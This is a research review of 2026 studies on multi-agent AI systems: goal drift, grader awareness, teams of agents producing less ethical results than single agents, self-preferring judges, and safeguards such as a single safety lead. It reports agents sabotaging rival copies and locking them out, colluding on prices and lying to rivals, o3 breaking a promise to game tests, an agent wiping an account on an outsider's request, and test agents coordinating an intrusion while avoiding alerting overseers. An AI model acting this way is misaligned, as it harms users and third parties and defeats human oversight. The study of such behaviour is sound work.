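Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had agents run a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximize profit, while news and messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. They measured drift as the share of money in green stocks instead of profitable ones. Over 30 steps, drift stayed close to zero for every model except GPT-4o-mini, the oldest.

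The newer models did worse when they took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after that model had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, although their instructions were still to maximize profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted the drift across the trading experiments. A new clerk who learns the job from a predecessor's files can pick up the predecessor's mistakes in the same way.

Another version of the experiment comes close to goal displacement. The agent had to minimize emissions until it passed a threshold and then switch to profit. The newer models took over after 32 steps of the first phase and ten more under GPT-4o-mini. Most correctly identified profit as the current goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they kept the green stocks from the earlier phase despite instructions to use the whole budget.

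Some apparent drift is confusion about the instructions. GPT-5-mini drifted when its prompt left unclear whether the budget included stocks it already held, and it stopped when the prompt made this clear. The effect of taking over from another agent also varied a lot between the trading task and a second task set in an emergency room. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may be more resistant to drift.

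*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In commitment drift, the goal disappears from the text the model is working from. In binding drift, the goal is still in the text, but the model no longer connects it to the right thing. For example, an agent told to close a customer's old account may still have the instruction but no longer identify which account is the old one. Repeating the instruction would fix commitment drift but not binding drift.

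Either kind can be hard to catch. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift builds up from actions that each look reasonable, so a final check may find it only after the agent has wasted a lot of work. But developers can usually remove drift by starting a fresh copy with a clean record, which doesn't work for a habit learned in training.

### What would reveal a module with its own goal?

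The experiments so far show models pursuing a measure, but not a separate part of the network pursuing it against the rest. More tests of behaviour may never settle whether such a part exists. MIRI's essay illustrates why with a program that should only ever print 1. A faulty program might print 1 for an extremely long time and then print 0. The longest such delay grows faster than any computable function of the program's length, so no practical amount of watching can rule out the fault. Someone who could read the program might spot it at once.

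Interpretability researchers try to read networks in this way, and they have found some relevant evidence. Højmark and colleagues summarize several of Anthropic's results. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to hack. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that awareness of a grader increases during training and is lower in deployment.

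The drop in reward shows that the network was using information about the grader, but not that its goal was to satisfy the grader. Similarly, a driver who knows where the speed cameras are will slow down near them, and would pay more fines if she forgot, even though she isn't driving in order to avoid fines.

To establish that a network is an inner optimizer, researchers would have to find both a process that compares possible actions and a stored criterion that ranks them. If they then changed the criterion, the network should pursue the new target just as skilfully. For example, if they replaced red with green in the maze agent's criterion, the agent should take sensible routes to green objects in mazes it has never seen. Hubinger and colleagues warned that no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists, so researchers would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a search.

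Even this would show only that the network as a whole has a goal. To show that one part had captured the rest, researchers would need to find mechanisms they could remove without destroying the model's ability to do the work. Those mechanisms would have to push towards what the grader rewards while the rest of the network pushed towards what the user wanted, and their effects would have to explain why the model did what the grader rewards. One of the late o3 version's written arguments looks a little like such a conflict, though a single reasoner weighing two considerations would write the same thing. In it, the model writes that OpenAI's leaders want honesty, reasons that the grader will check only whether the tests pass, and breaks its promise.

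## Do AI subagents lose sight of the overall goal when work is divided?

A subagent gets its narrow aim from a single handoff note and may also know the wider goal, whereas a learned module can acquire a narrow aim over thousands of training attempts. To test whether dividing work does harm, researchers give the same job to one copy of a model and to a team of copies. The copies have the same training, so if the team treats people worse than the single copy does, something about working as a team is probably responsible. For several Claude models, the team did treat people worse, sometimes by a wide margin. Most comparisons using GPT models showed no gap.

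### Consultants and coders

Shen and colleagues made this comparison on 12 tasks. In ten, the AI worked as a consultancy writing a proposal for a client, and the most profitable advice would hurt somebody. The researchers based each of these requests on a major enforcement action by a different US federal agency. In one, a bank wants to earn more from lending, and according to its data, the most profitable customers are poorer and minority households that keep refinancing. (The lender Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle a real discriminatory lending case.) Other requests concern painkiller sales, export sanctions, layoffs and a car plant.

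The consultancy team had managers, specialists such as a cost analyst, and interns who did tasks such as searching the web. They emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the proposal. The single agent received the same request, a list of the team's roles, and an instruction to imagine the consultants' discussion before writing.

The other two tasks were software projects in which a project manager divided the work among coders, who approved one another's code. One was an earlier version of the sepsis program. The other was a news recommender that had to pick the 50 articles likely to get the most views. False stories in its collection tended to get more views than true ones.

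Every result received a business score and an ethics score. Seven language models from different companies graded the proposals on both, using a scale from 1 to 7. The business score came from a rubric for consulting competitions, which covers criteria such as original ideas, concrete steps and money saved. The ethics score came from eight questions about matters such as discrimination and cruelty, adapted from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude. It therefore measures whether a team of Claude models meets its developer's standard, which is narrower than whether the team is ethical. The researchers scored the software directly, by running each finished program on new data and counting the costs, views, missed patients and false articles. They then rescaled all the scores to run from 0 to 1.

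With Claude Opus 4.1, the model used for the main results, teams did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. The average ethics gap was 0.48 in the consultancy, 0.15 on the sepsis task and 0.14 on the news task. Shen and colleagues report one of the starkest contrasts for the bank's request, where the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. In one run, the single agent refused to help target vulnerable borrowers and suggested products that would help them build credit. One team proposed finding customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles.

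### Is the gap only a matter of refusals?

Single agents refused more often than teams, which contributed to this pattern because a refusal earns a top ethics score and a poor business score. But refusals account for only about 22% of the single agents' ethics advantage in the consultancy. On the original seven-point scale, that advantage was 2.92 points with refusals included and 2.27 without them. On the painkiller request, for example, single agents averaged 5.16 and teams 3.42.

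It isn't clear that the refusals should be excluded at all. When some agents in a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. If each agent independently refused 30% of requests, a team of ten that continued without its refusers would stop only when all ten refused, or about six times in a million. Copies of one model will tend to refuse the same requests, so the real difference between a team and a single agent is much smaller, but the team still loses some of the protection that a single agent's refusal provides.

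The AI graders might also have rewarded cautious wording over harmless advice. To check this, Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing who wrote them. They told the raters to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal and to give no credit for careful language. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and the teams' 0.38. The AI graders had given the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42, so the gap was somewhat smaller in the human ratings but still large. The human ratings correlated only moderately with the AI graders' (0.57), and because only one person rated each proposal, we can't tell how well people would have agreed with one another.

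### Narrow tasks and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues read the teams' transcripts and identified two main causes. One was that dividing a task narrowed what each agent thought about. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did their part without considering ethics.

In one bad run of the news task, a coder wrote documentation that promised to limit misinformation, while another coder wrote a ranking program that put the articles with the *highest* misinformation scores at the top. False articles made up 88% of the team's top 50, compared with 20% in a single agent's run. The team's list also drew more views (4.1 million, compared with the single agent's 2.7 million), so someone checking only the business figure would have missed the problem.

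Shen and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the fact that neither coder could see the other's work. The coder that wrote the ranking called it a "priority score", so it may have thought it was listing articles for a moderator to inspect. If so, it was still trying to counter misinformation and had only misunderstood what the list was for.

The other cause was that objections didn't reach the final result intact. Agents in the consultancy ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and left the senders out of later messages. In the lending case, the team kept its plan and responded to the concerns by adding a compliance framework to document business reasons for the plan in case regulators asked. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to helpfulness, because a model trained to be helpful tends to add a caveat to a colleague's bad idea rather than reject it. A similar problem seems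 to affect how well teams perform. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that self-organizing teams of language models, unlike human teams, don't match their best member.

Transcripts can show that these things happened, but not how much of the gap they caused. Single agents and teams also designed their software differently. In 30 of 50 runs on the news task, single agents combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters, while teams relied on the model's predictions alone in 37 of 50 runs. A filter might be missing because an assignment was narrow, or just because a team tries more approaches.

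### Testing, discovery and repair

Srinivasan and colleagues tried to measure the causes using the sepsis task, which has two incompatible targets. They compared single agents with basic teams on five Claude models, both on this task and on the news recommender. The table gives the single agent's advantage in percentage points, based on the share of sepsis cases caught and the share of recommended news articles that were true.

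| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Keeping to the budget doesn't fully explain why the basic Mythos teams missed so many sepsis cases. Mythos teams with the strongest safeguards the researchers tried caught 84 percentage points more cases, so the basic teams can't have caught more than about 16% on average. The budget covers 14 treatments, which would let a program that chose perfectly catch half of the cases, while one that chose at random from the 100 patients would catch about 14%. The basic teams' programs must usually have discharged nearly everybody or treated many of the wrong patients.

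Srinivasan and colleagues suspected that no agent was taking responsibility for the whole program. They had a language model read each agent's transcript and record whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, had seen it fail patients, and had tried to fix the failure. The model had to support each "yes" with a quotation. Mythos teams tested less often than single agents and discovered harm less often, even though any of their nine agents could have discovered it. When they did discover harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents said that a colleague should fix it, others argued that it didn't need fixing, and others said nothing.

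The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours account for. Suppose single agents attempt a repair in 80% of runs and teams in 30%, and that programs from either catch 90% of cases after an attempted repair and 50% without one. Single agents then average 82% and teams 62%. The 20-point gap disappears if we compare only the runs with an attempted repair, or only those without, so in this example repair accounts for the whole gap.

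The analysis covered 1,054 runs on the five models, including runs by teams with some added safeguards. Single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more sepsis cases than basic teams on average. The difference fell to 18.4 points when the researchers controlled for testing, to 16.8 when they also controlled for discovery, and to 3.9 when they also controlled for attempted repair. Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the single-agent advantage.

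Forcing a team to test and repair its program would not necessarily close 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned which runs used a team, so the team caused the overall gap, but the agents decided whether to attempt a repair. An agent that understands the patient records well may be more likely to notice a failure and may also write a better program to begin with. The analysis would then wrongly attribute some of the benefit of that understanding to the repair. The results for discovery show how misleading such a figure can be. Among runs alike in testing and repair, those in which an agent discovered harm scored about 18 points lower, probably because a bad program gives an agent more harm to notice, rather than because noticing missed cases endangers patients.

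The definition of repair is also a problem because it included only attempts to protect patients. An agent that saw the missed cases and decided to stay within the budget was counted as attempting no repair. The measure therefore partly reflects which of the two goals the agent preferred, which is close to the outcome it is supposed to explain. The model that read the transcripts was also given each program's final score in advance, although it was told not to reason backward from the score. So the analysis is good evidence that teams and single agents differ over what to do about a failing program, but weaker evidence that a lost sense of responsibility is the reason.

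On the news task, the same three behaviours account for only 16% of the single-agent advantage, and even that could be due to chance. Basic teams discovered a problem in only about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task, and the Mythos teams never did. Something else must explain most of the advantage on the news task, perhaps the differences in design that Shen and colleagues found.

### Which models show the gap?

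More capable models had larger gaps on the sepsis task, but Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the smallest gap on the news task. A developer who tested Mythos only on news would have concluded that its teams were nearly as safe as a single agent. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because the news test included only 45 true articles, so any full list of 50 had to contain at least five false ones. But the models rank so differently on the two tasks that results on one are a poor guide to results on the other. Srinivasan and colleagues also repeated the consultancy tasks and again found a clear gap with Opus 4.1. They found some gaps with Opus 4.7 and smaller ones with the other models.

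Shen and colleagues also found large gaps with Sonnet 4, but much smaller ones on most tasks with the newer Opus 4.5. They found no general gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini, though this offers only limited reassurance. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, so its teams' scores had little room to fall, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send emails in the right format. The graders had also judged these OpenAI models by Claude's constitution. When the researchers wrote a new rubric based on OpenAI's published standard, single agents scored higher than teams on some requests, including the bank's, where the difference was 1.4 points.

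The team's structure seems to matter less than the model. Shen and colleagues generated 90 versions of the consultancy with between 3 and 16 agents, some with strict hierarchies and some with none. These differences had little effect on ethics scores. The share of agents instructed to disregard ethics had a much stronger effect.

### When each agent works for somebody else

All of these teams worked for a single client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied what happens when each user has a separate agent and the users have to share something. It compared teams of these agents with a single agent that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings. The tests used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and the teams produced worse results for the group in all four settings.

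In one setting, researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. A single Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team of Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Many agents in the teams never did anything. As Sonnet 5 teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, so the average number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. In a similar setting, agents merged software changes before a deadline. The single agent nearly always merged the more valuable change in a pair first, but teams did so for fewer than half of the pairs.

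Inaction was also a problem at a simulated clinic. The calendar was full, so an urgent patient could get a same-day appointment only if an agent moved a routine one. In some scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls. Opus 5 teams handled 70% of these cases successfully, compared with 85% for the single agent. Lack of information explains only part of the difference. In 80% of the cases the team missed, some agent had all the facts by the end, and in 57% the agent handling the patient had them when it last acted. That agent often booked the patient for a later day without moving a routine appointment.

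The agents arranging group meals and trips had a simpler problem with timing. One user in each group made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed team runs, but it reached that agent's context in time in only 47–67%, depending on the model. Agents that had the request in time honoured it in 56–68% of cases, compared with 19–36% for those that didn't. This looks more like rushed, poorly coordinated communication than a loss of purpose.

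Some agents interfered with one another. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value for the group, though not necessarily for the user who lost a job. In the meal and travel setting, 65% to 77% of team runs included at least one edit that went against the special request. More than half of the Claude teams' runs in that setting also included an unsupported claim about a person. A Claude model identified these claims, and nobody checked its judgments against a human's. The researchers found no proof that either behaviour caused the poor results.

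Nobody gave these agents the group's welfare as a goal, so they can't have lost sight of it. They are closer to the members of Cyert and March's coalition than to a hospital's coders. The drop in participation is still relevant because each agent had the same kind of assignment in a large team as in a small one. Paliskara and colleagues think the drop is consistent with no agent taking responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. But the larger teams also faced different scenarios, so team size may not fully explain the drop.

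### Narrow loyalty or narrow instructions?

The sepsis coders resemble March and Simon's sales managers, who came to see their department's task as the company's goal. But they may simply have done what they were told. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that staying within an assignment can be sensible, since an agent that takes on unassigned work can also cause harm. Most people would not want a coder to rewrite seven colleagues' modules whenever it disagreed with them.

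The existing evidence fits sub-goal identification rather poorly. The coders knew both of the hospital's targets, and some of them saw the missed cases, called them a problem and said another agent should deal with them. A manager who had come to believe that the company existed to sell wouldn't talk that way about a failure elsewhere in the company.

Simple obedience doesn't explain the gap well either. In one version of the team, the researchers told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, but this didn't reliably close the gap. Obedient coders should have followed that broader instruction. Diffusion of responsibility explains this more easily, because eight coders who are each told they are responsible can still leave the work to one another.

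Agents may also abandon their own reasoning under pressure from other agents. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) examined this and found that changing the order in which the other agents appeared recovered up to 24 percentage points of accuracy, and that groups from one model family did more damage than mixed groups. Despite the title, this sounds more like conformity than inaction. It could lead a reviewer to approve code it would have rejected on its own.

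These explanations are hard to separate because the team experiments change two things at once. The single agent has the whole task and no colleagues, whereas a coder has one module and several colleagues. In their 1968 study of bystanders, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané avoided this problem by giving everyone the same instructions and varying how many other people they believed were listening. Participants heard over an intercom what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the call ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were. The difference therefore came from the supposed presence of other people.

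A similar experiment with a coder would be easy to run. Researchers could give it one module and both of the hospital's targets, then tell it either that seven colleagues are building the rest or that the rest is finished and nobody else will look at the program. If the coder tests the whole program only when it believes it is alone, it is showing diffusion of responsibility. If it stops at its own module in both cases, the narrow instruction is enough to explain the failure.

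Researchers could test for sub-goal identification by letting the coder work for several hours, then showing it that the program is missing sepsis cases and explicitly permitting it to spend its remaining time on anything in the project. An obedient coder should turn to the missed cases, while one that has come to identify with its module should keep polishing it. But if a fresh copy with the same assignment also keeps polishing the module, the handoff note is the more likely cause.

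## Have AI components steered the systems they belong to?

To capture a system, a component must shift it from its known purpose toward the component's own objective. A coder that finishes its module and ignores missed sepsis cases fails its team, but it doesn't steer the team toward a goal of its own. Researchers recorded plenty of trouble among AI agents in 2026, but much of it was conflict between equals or collusion among several agents, with no single component steering the rest.

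### Three agents on one codebase

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) provides the clearest example of conflict. Researchers told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes for each model tested.

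Every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The copies protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals' work with increasingly aggressive methods. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down competing programs, and planted code disguised as a rival's. One copy of Mythos Preview considered revoking the other two copies' access, and weighed the possible harm to real colleagues against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

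Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one copy locking the others out, or never settled. Copies of Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5's episodes ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the copies apologized in written notes, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to step in. The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look slightly more peaceful than it was, because Mythos copies often locked the others out before making peace.

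The escalation resembles Gouldner's circle of distrust, but without the resentment. A wrong guess about why the work kept changing was apparently enough.

This was conflict between peers with no common purpose, so a winner couldn't lead the system away from one. Several Mythos 5 episodes came closer to capture, because the copies agreed to settle the matter with a performance contest between the languages. The copy assigned to Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but still favour Rust, while taking care "not to be seen as metric shopping". The others lost, conceded gracefully, and abandoned what their users had asked for. If an owner had wanted the most suitable language and the chosen tests had led to a different one, the episode would have met all three conditions. But no owner had said what to look for, and Rust may simply have been faster.

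Agents can also overwhelm a shared system without fighting each other. Anthropic asked some agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with about 30 automatic requests per second. In one run they submitted 2.4 million, and the system accepted 117.

### Collusion over prices

Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same product in a simulated market. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximize its own profit.

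Suppose the wholesale price is 10, four sellers charge 14, and customers buy 100 units per round from whoever is cheapest. Each seller earns 100 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 13.90 takes every customer and earns 390. But if the others respond by dropping to 10, nobody earns anything in later rounds, so with four or more rounds to play, the seller earns less by cutting its price than by staying at 14. The sellers can therefore keep prices high without an agreement, provided each can see the others' prices and expects them to retaliate. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) similarly lists internal monitoring and a credible punishment among the requirements for stable collusion.

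When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings. The evidence of collusion is stronger in the version with the channel, because the agents put their price floors in writing. Without the channel, copies of one model with identical costs might have chosen the same price independently, and competing sellers match prices too. Thinking alike doesn't always help agents collude. In another of Anthropic's games, agents could gain by cooperating, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which hurt everyone.

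The tendency to collude seems to depend on training and instructions. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts that Claude began lying to rivals and forming cartels in a simulated vending business after Anthropic added training in business and in resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* describes a separate experiment in which prompts worded in terms of efficiency sped up tacit collusion, even though they contained no instruction to collude.

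This hurts customers, but it is hard to call it capture. Each agent was maximizing profit, as instructed, and no seller steered the others toward an aim they didn't share. It would be different if one company had set up the agents as rival suppliers to get a low price. The company would then have had a clear purpose, and its own components would together have defeated it.

### Graders that prefer their own answers

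Developers use models to score other models' answers, then use the scores to compare and train those models. If a grader favours answers like its own, the whole system could drift towards such answers without any open conflict. Early studies of this bias often counted how frequently a model preferred its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model is right to prefer its own answers when they are better than its rivals'.

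*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing different judges' opinions of the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. If the model that wrote an answer ranks it third and the other seven rank it fifth on average, the bias is two places.

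All eight models favoured their own answers, including models whose answers ranked among the weakest, and the average bias was 1.22 places. The models can't all have been right about their own work, because the places in a ranking of eight add up to 36, and a bias of 1.22 implies that the places they gave their own answers added up to only about 27.5. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

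A precise checklist doesn't eliminate models' bias toward their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), 12 models judged work against yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify. On coding problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly mark a failed criterion as passed in its own code as in code from unrelated models. These errors were uncommon, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, which could easily change which model looks best. Several judges, however, graded their own medical answers more harshly than other models' answers.

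A model may favor its own answers more because they fit its standards than because they are its own. It presumably writes the kind of answer it rates highly, just as a teacher who values brevity writes short essays and gives short essays good marks. When Ansari and colleagues told the judges who had written each answer, the bias shrank slightly, by 0.09 places.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models judged sets of story requirements that models had picked from a common pool. When the judges didn't know which model had picked each set, they no longer preferred their own. But they raised their scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for sets labelled as another model's, even when the labels were false. This is hard to reconcile with the medical study, where names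 slightly weakened the bias, and the two tasks are too different for us to tell why.

A grader that favors its own style could capture a system without intending to. The purpose is known, and some models show this preference across several tasks, but evidence of an effect on the whole system is missing. Pombal and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own judgments might learn to satisfy its own preferences instead of improving. They measured bias in the scores but didn't train a model on those scores to see whether it got worse.

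### Influence through information and requests

A component that supplies information can affect decisions it has no authority to make. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted "scouts". One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar by comparing them, but nobody had warned it that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

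This experiment is close to a controlled test of capture. The researchers kept the system's purpose fixed and varied how often the scout lied, so they could tell that the lies caused the bad decisions. But the scout had no objective, and its lies made decisions worse without steering them toward any particular outcome. Researchers could complete the test with a scout that always favours one route.

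Having the decisive information doesn't guarantee influence, though. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two investments. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual members held pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%. Unlike Crozier's maintenance men, an agent gains no power from a crucial fact that it doesn't mention or that the group ignores.

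An outsider can sometimes steer an agent just by asking. For *Agents of Chaos*, in February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own machines, and invited 20 researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Some agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and others on Kimi K2.5.

One researcher asked Ash, a Kimi agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a fictional password secret, then pressed it to delete the email that mentioned the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, and eventually offered to reset its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and confirmed when Ash double-checked, although the account wasn't hers. Ash reset the account and lost access to its mail, without reliably checking that the secret was gone.

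This meets the standard for capture by an outside interest quite well. Ash was supposed to serve its owner, the researcher had said what she wanted, and the logs connect her requests to the reset. But the damage was limited to one email account. The security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, also warns against giving untrusted people direct access, and Shapira and colleagues had ignored it. They were testing whether such failures could happen and did not estimate how often they do.

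### Did OpenAI's test agents form an organization?

After the roughly 1,200 OpenAI test agents began cooperating in July 2026, they turned from their assigned tasks to satisfying the scorer. According to Törnberg, about 700 of them took part in an intrusion at another company, Hugging Face.

Garicano argues that the agents had built an organization, with a division of labour, internal rules, a memory and an allocation of authority. OpenAI had set up and graded each agent as an individual, which left them free to make side agreements, like the men in the bank wiring room. Once they could communicate, one agent could run an experiment and the others could use what it learned. Many of the tasks were also impossible, so an agent that followed the rules was certain to fail, while one that joined a scheme might succeed and at worst would also fail.

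Garicano doesn't claim to know what goes on inside the agents. He borrows Milton Friedman's example of a billiards player, who shoots as if he had solved the equations of motion. That description is useful if it predicts the shots, so we can judge Garicano's account by how well it predicts what the agents did.

Goal displacement explains well why the agents started coordinating. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the first step of the incident and found that agents unable to finish a task asked for help on a shared channel nobody had assigned to them. A line in their configuration that listed the channel was enough for them to begin coordinating there.

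Garicano's account explains less well why the agents helped one another. An agent that cares only about its own score should read the others' discoveries and contribute nothing. But *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the agents often helped their peers when it did nothing for their own tasks. Some even gave up their own chance of success so that the group could learn something. Cotra helped investigate the incident for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research.

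A few of these sacrifices were small. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) reports that recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* quotes one agent that reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." But many of these agents seem to have received nothing in return, unlike Tirole's supervisor, who keeps quiet in exchange for a side payment.

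Training offers a simpler explanation. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training its models to work as subagents played an important part, because it taught them to defer to other agents. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers who train agents to coordinate on large coding projects should expect them to coordinate elsewhere too. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of parts of the incident, provides some rough support. When the researchers added a sentence telling agents that they had been trained to collaborate, the agents sought each other out much more often. But the agents may have taken the sentence as an invitation to collaborate, so this doesn't show what real training would do.

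The difference between the two explanations matters in practice because a collusion-proof test would stop agents that cooperate only for gain, but might not stop agents that help their peers without gaining anything.

Tomer Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, prefers a comparison with disasters, in which people who lose their usual means of communication gather on whatever channel remains and improvise norms and leaders. The comparison fits the unpaid help better than a theory of side payments does. But Simon fitted it to two incidents after they had happened, and it is hard to disprove because an improvising crowd could do almost anything.

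Garicano's claim about hidden agreements is only partly right, since OpenAI, as the principal, was uninformed largely because it wasn't looking. Axios reports that investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did. But a commenter on the LessWrong post, citing the investigators' report, notes that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to hide from people. Much of the exchange was close to English, and OpenAI repeatedly failed to notice it, according to *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026).

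The incident also can't test Garicano's strongest claim, that agents with good individual incentives would still go wrong as a group, because these agents did not have good incentives to begin with. Nearly all the agents in the reproduction tried to cheat, and Anderson thinks the original agents were unlikely to find one another unless they were already looking for a way to cheat.

As a group, the agents come fairly close to meeting the standard for capture. OpenAI wanted to measure what each could do alone, but the agents' actions turned the exercise toward getting a high score. Other experiments, such as those on OpenAI's o3, provide separate evidence that training can make models aim for a high score. But the agents that colluded here were parts of a test, and it is much less clear that any one of them steered the others.

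Garicano describes one agent as the boss and instigator. *The Hermon Moment* notes METR's finding that this agent was not the main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face, and describes the agents' order as both horizontal and vertical. The agents seem to have deferred partly to the shared channel itself, which Leech and Fraser write that they treated much like instructions from a developer. This deference sometimes prevented harm. For example, when one agent proposed emailing a real person, another vetoed the idea and the first obeyed.

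*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) counts 163 agents that first read the shared messages late in the attack, of which 142 (87%) joined it, typically within about 20 minutes. But the messages didn't draw in every agent. Of the 166 that were already on the channel and not attacking at that point, 65 never joined. The eleven agents that investigators' software identified as the most important coordinators had all finished by early on 12 July, as the attack wound down. That timing suggests that the attack depended on them, but it could also mean that coordinators and followers were running out of budget at the same time. The coordinators also apparently had the same goal as the agents they organized. To show that a coordinator had captured the group, investigators would need to find that it led the others toward a goal they didn't already have.

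## Which safeguards have worked in AI systems built from parts?

Giving one agent authority over the whole result is the best-supported safeguard that researchers have tested in AI teams. Penalties and limits built into software have worked in narrower settings, while extra review and extra discussion have mostly helped less than hoped. Nearly all of this evidence dates from 2026, and most of it concerns agents that neglect a goal or coordinate badly. Very little tests a safeguard against a component that pulls the system toward its own objective.

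### One agent in charge of the whole result

Each coder in the sepsis teams built one module, and nobody was responsible for making sure the assembled program protected patients. Srinivasan and colleagues tried two ways to fix this. In some teams, the manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, who was responsible for the finished program and could change any coder's files. In others, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work, and every coder received it. Some teams had both. The closest human counterparts are a chief engineer who is responsible for the whole machine and a set of design requirements that every department works from.

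The table shows each arrangement's improvement over the basic team in percentage points, averaged over five Claude models. The sepsis score is the share of sepsis cases caught, and the news score is the share of recommended articles that were true.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
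| Team with both | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |

The group chat's gain on the sepsis task and the safety lead's gain on the news task could easily be due to chance.

Some results differed greatly from the averages. On the sepsis task, a lead raised the score of Mythos Preview teams by 79 points but made no difference for Opus 4.1 teams, which already scored close to a single agent. With Opus 4.7, even the lead and the specification together recovered only 29 of the 36 points that separated the basic team from a single agent. On the news task, a lead alone lowered the score of Opus 4.1 teams by about 6 points. The lead and the specification together brought teams within a few points of a single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, where they recovered about 4 of 12 points.

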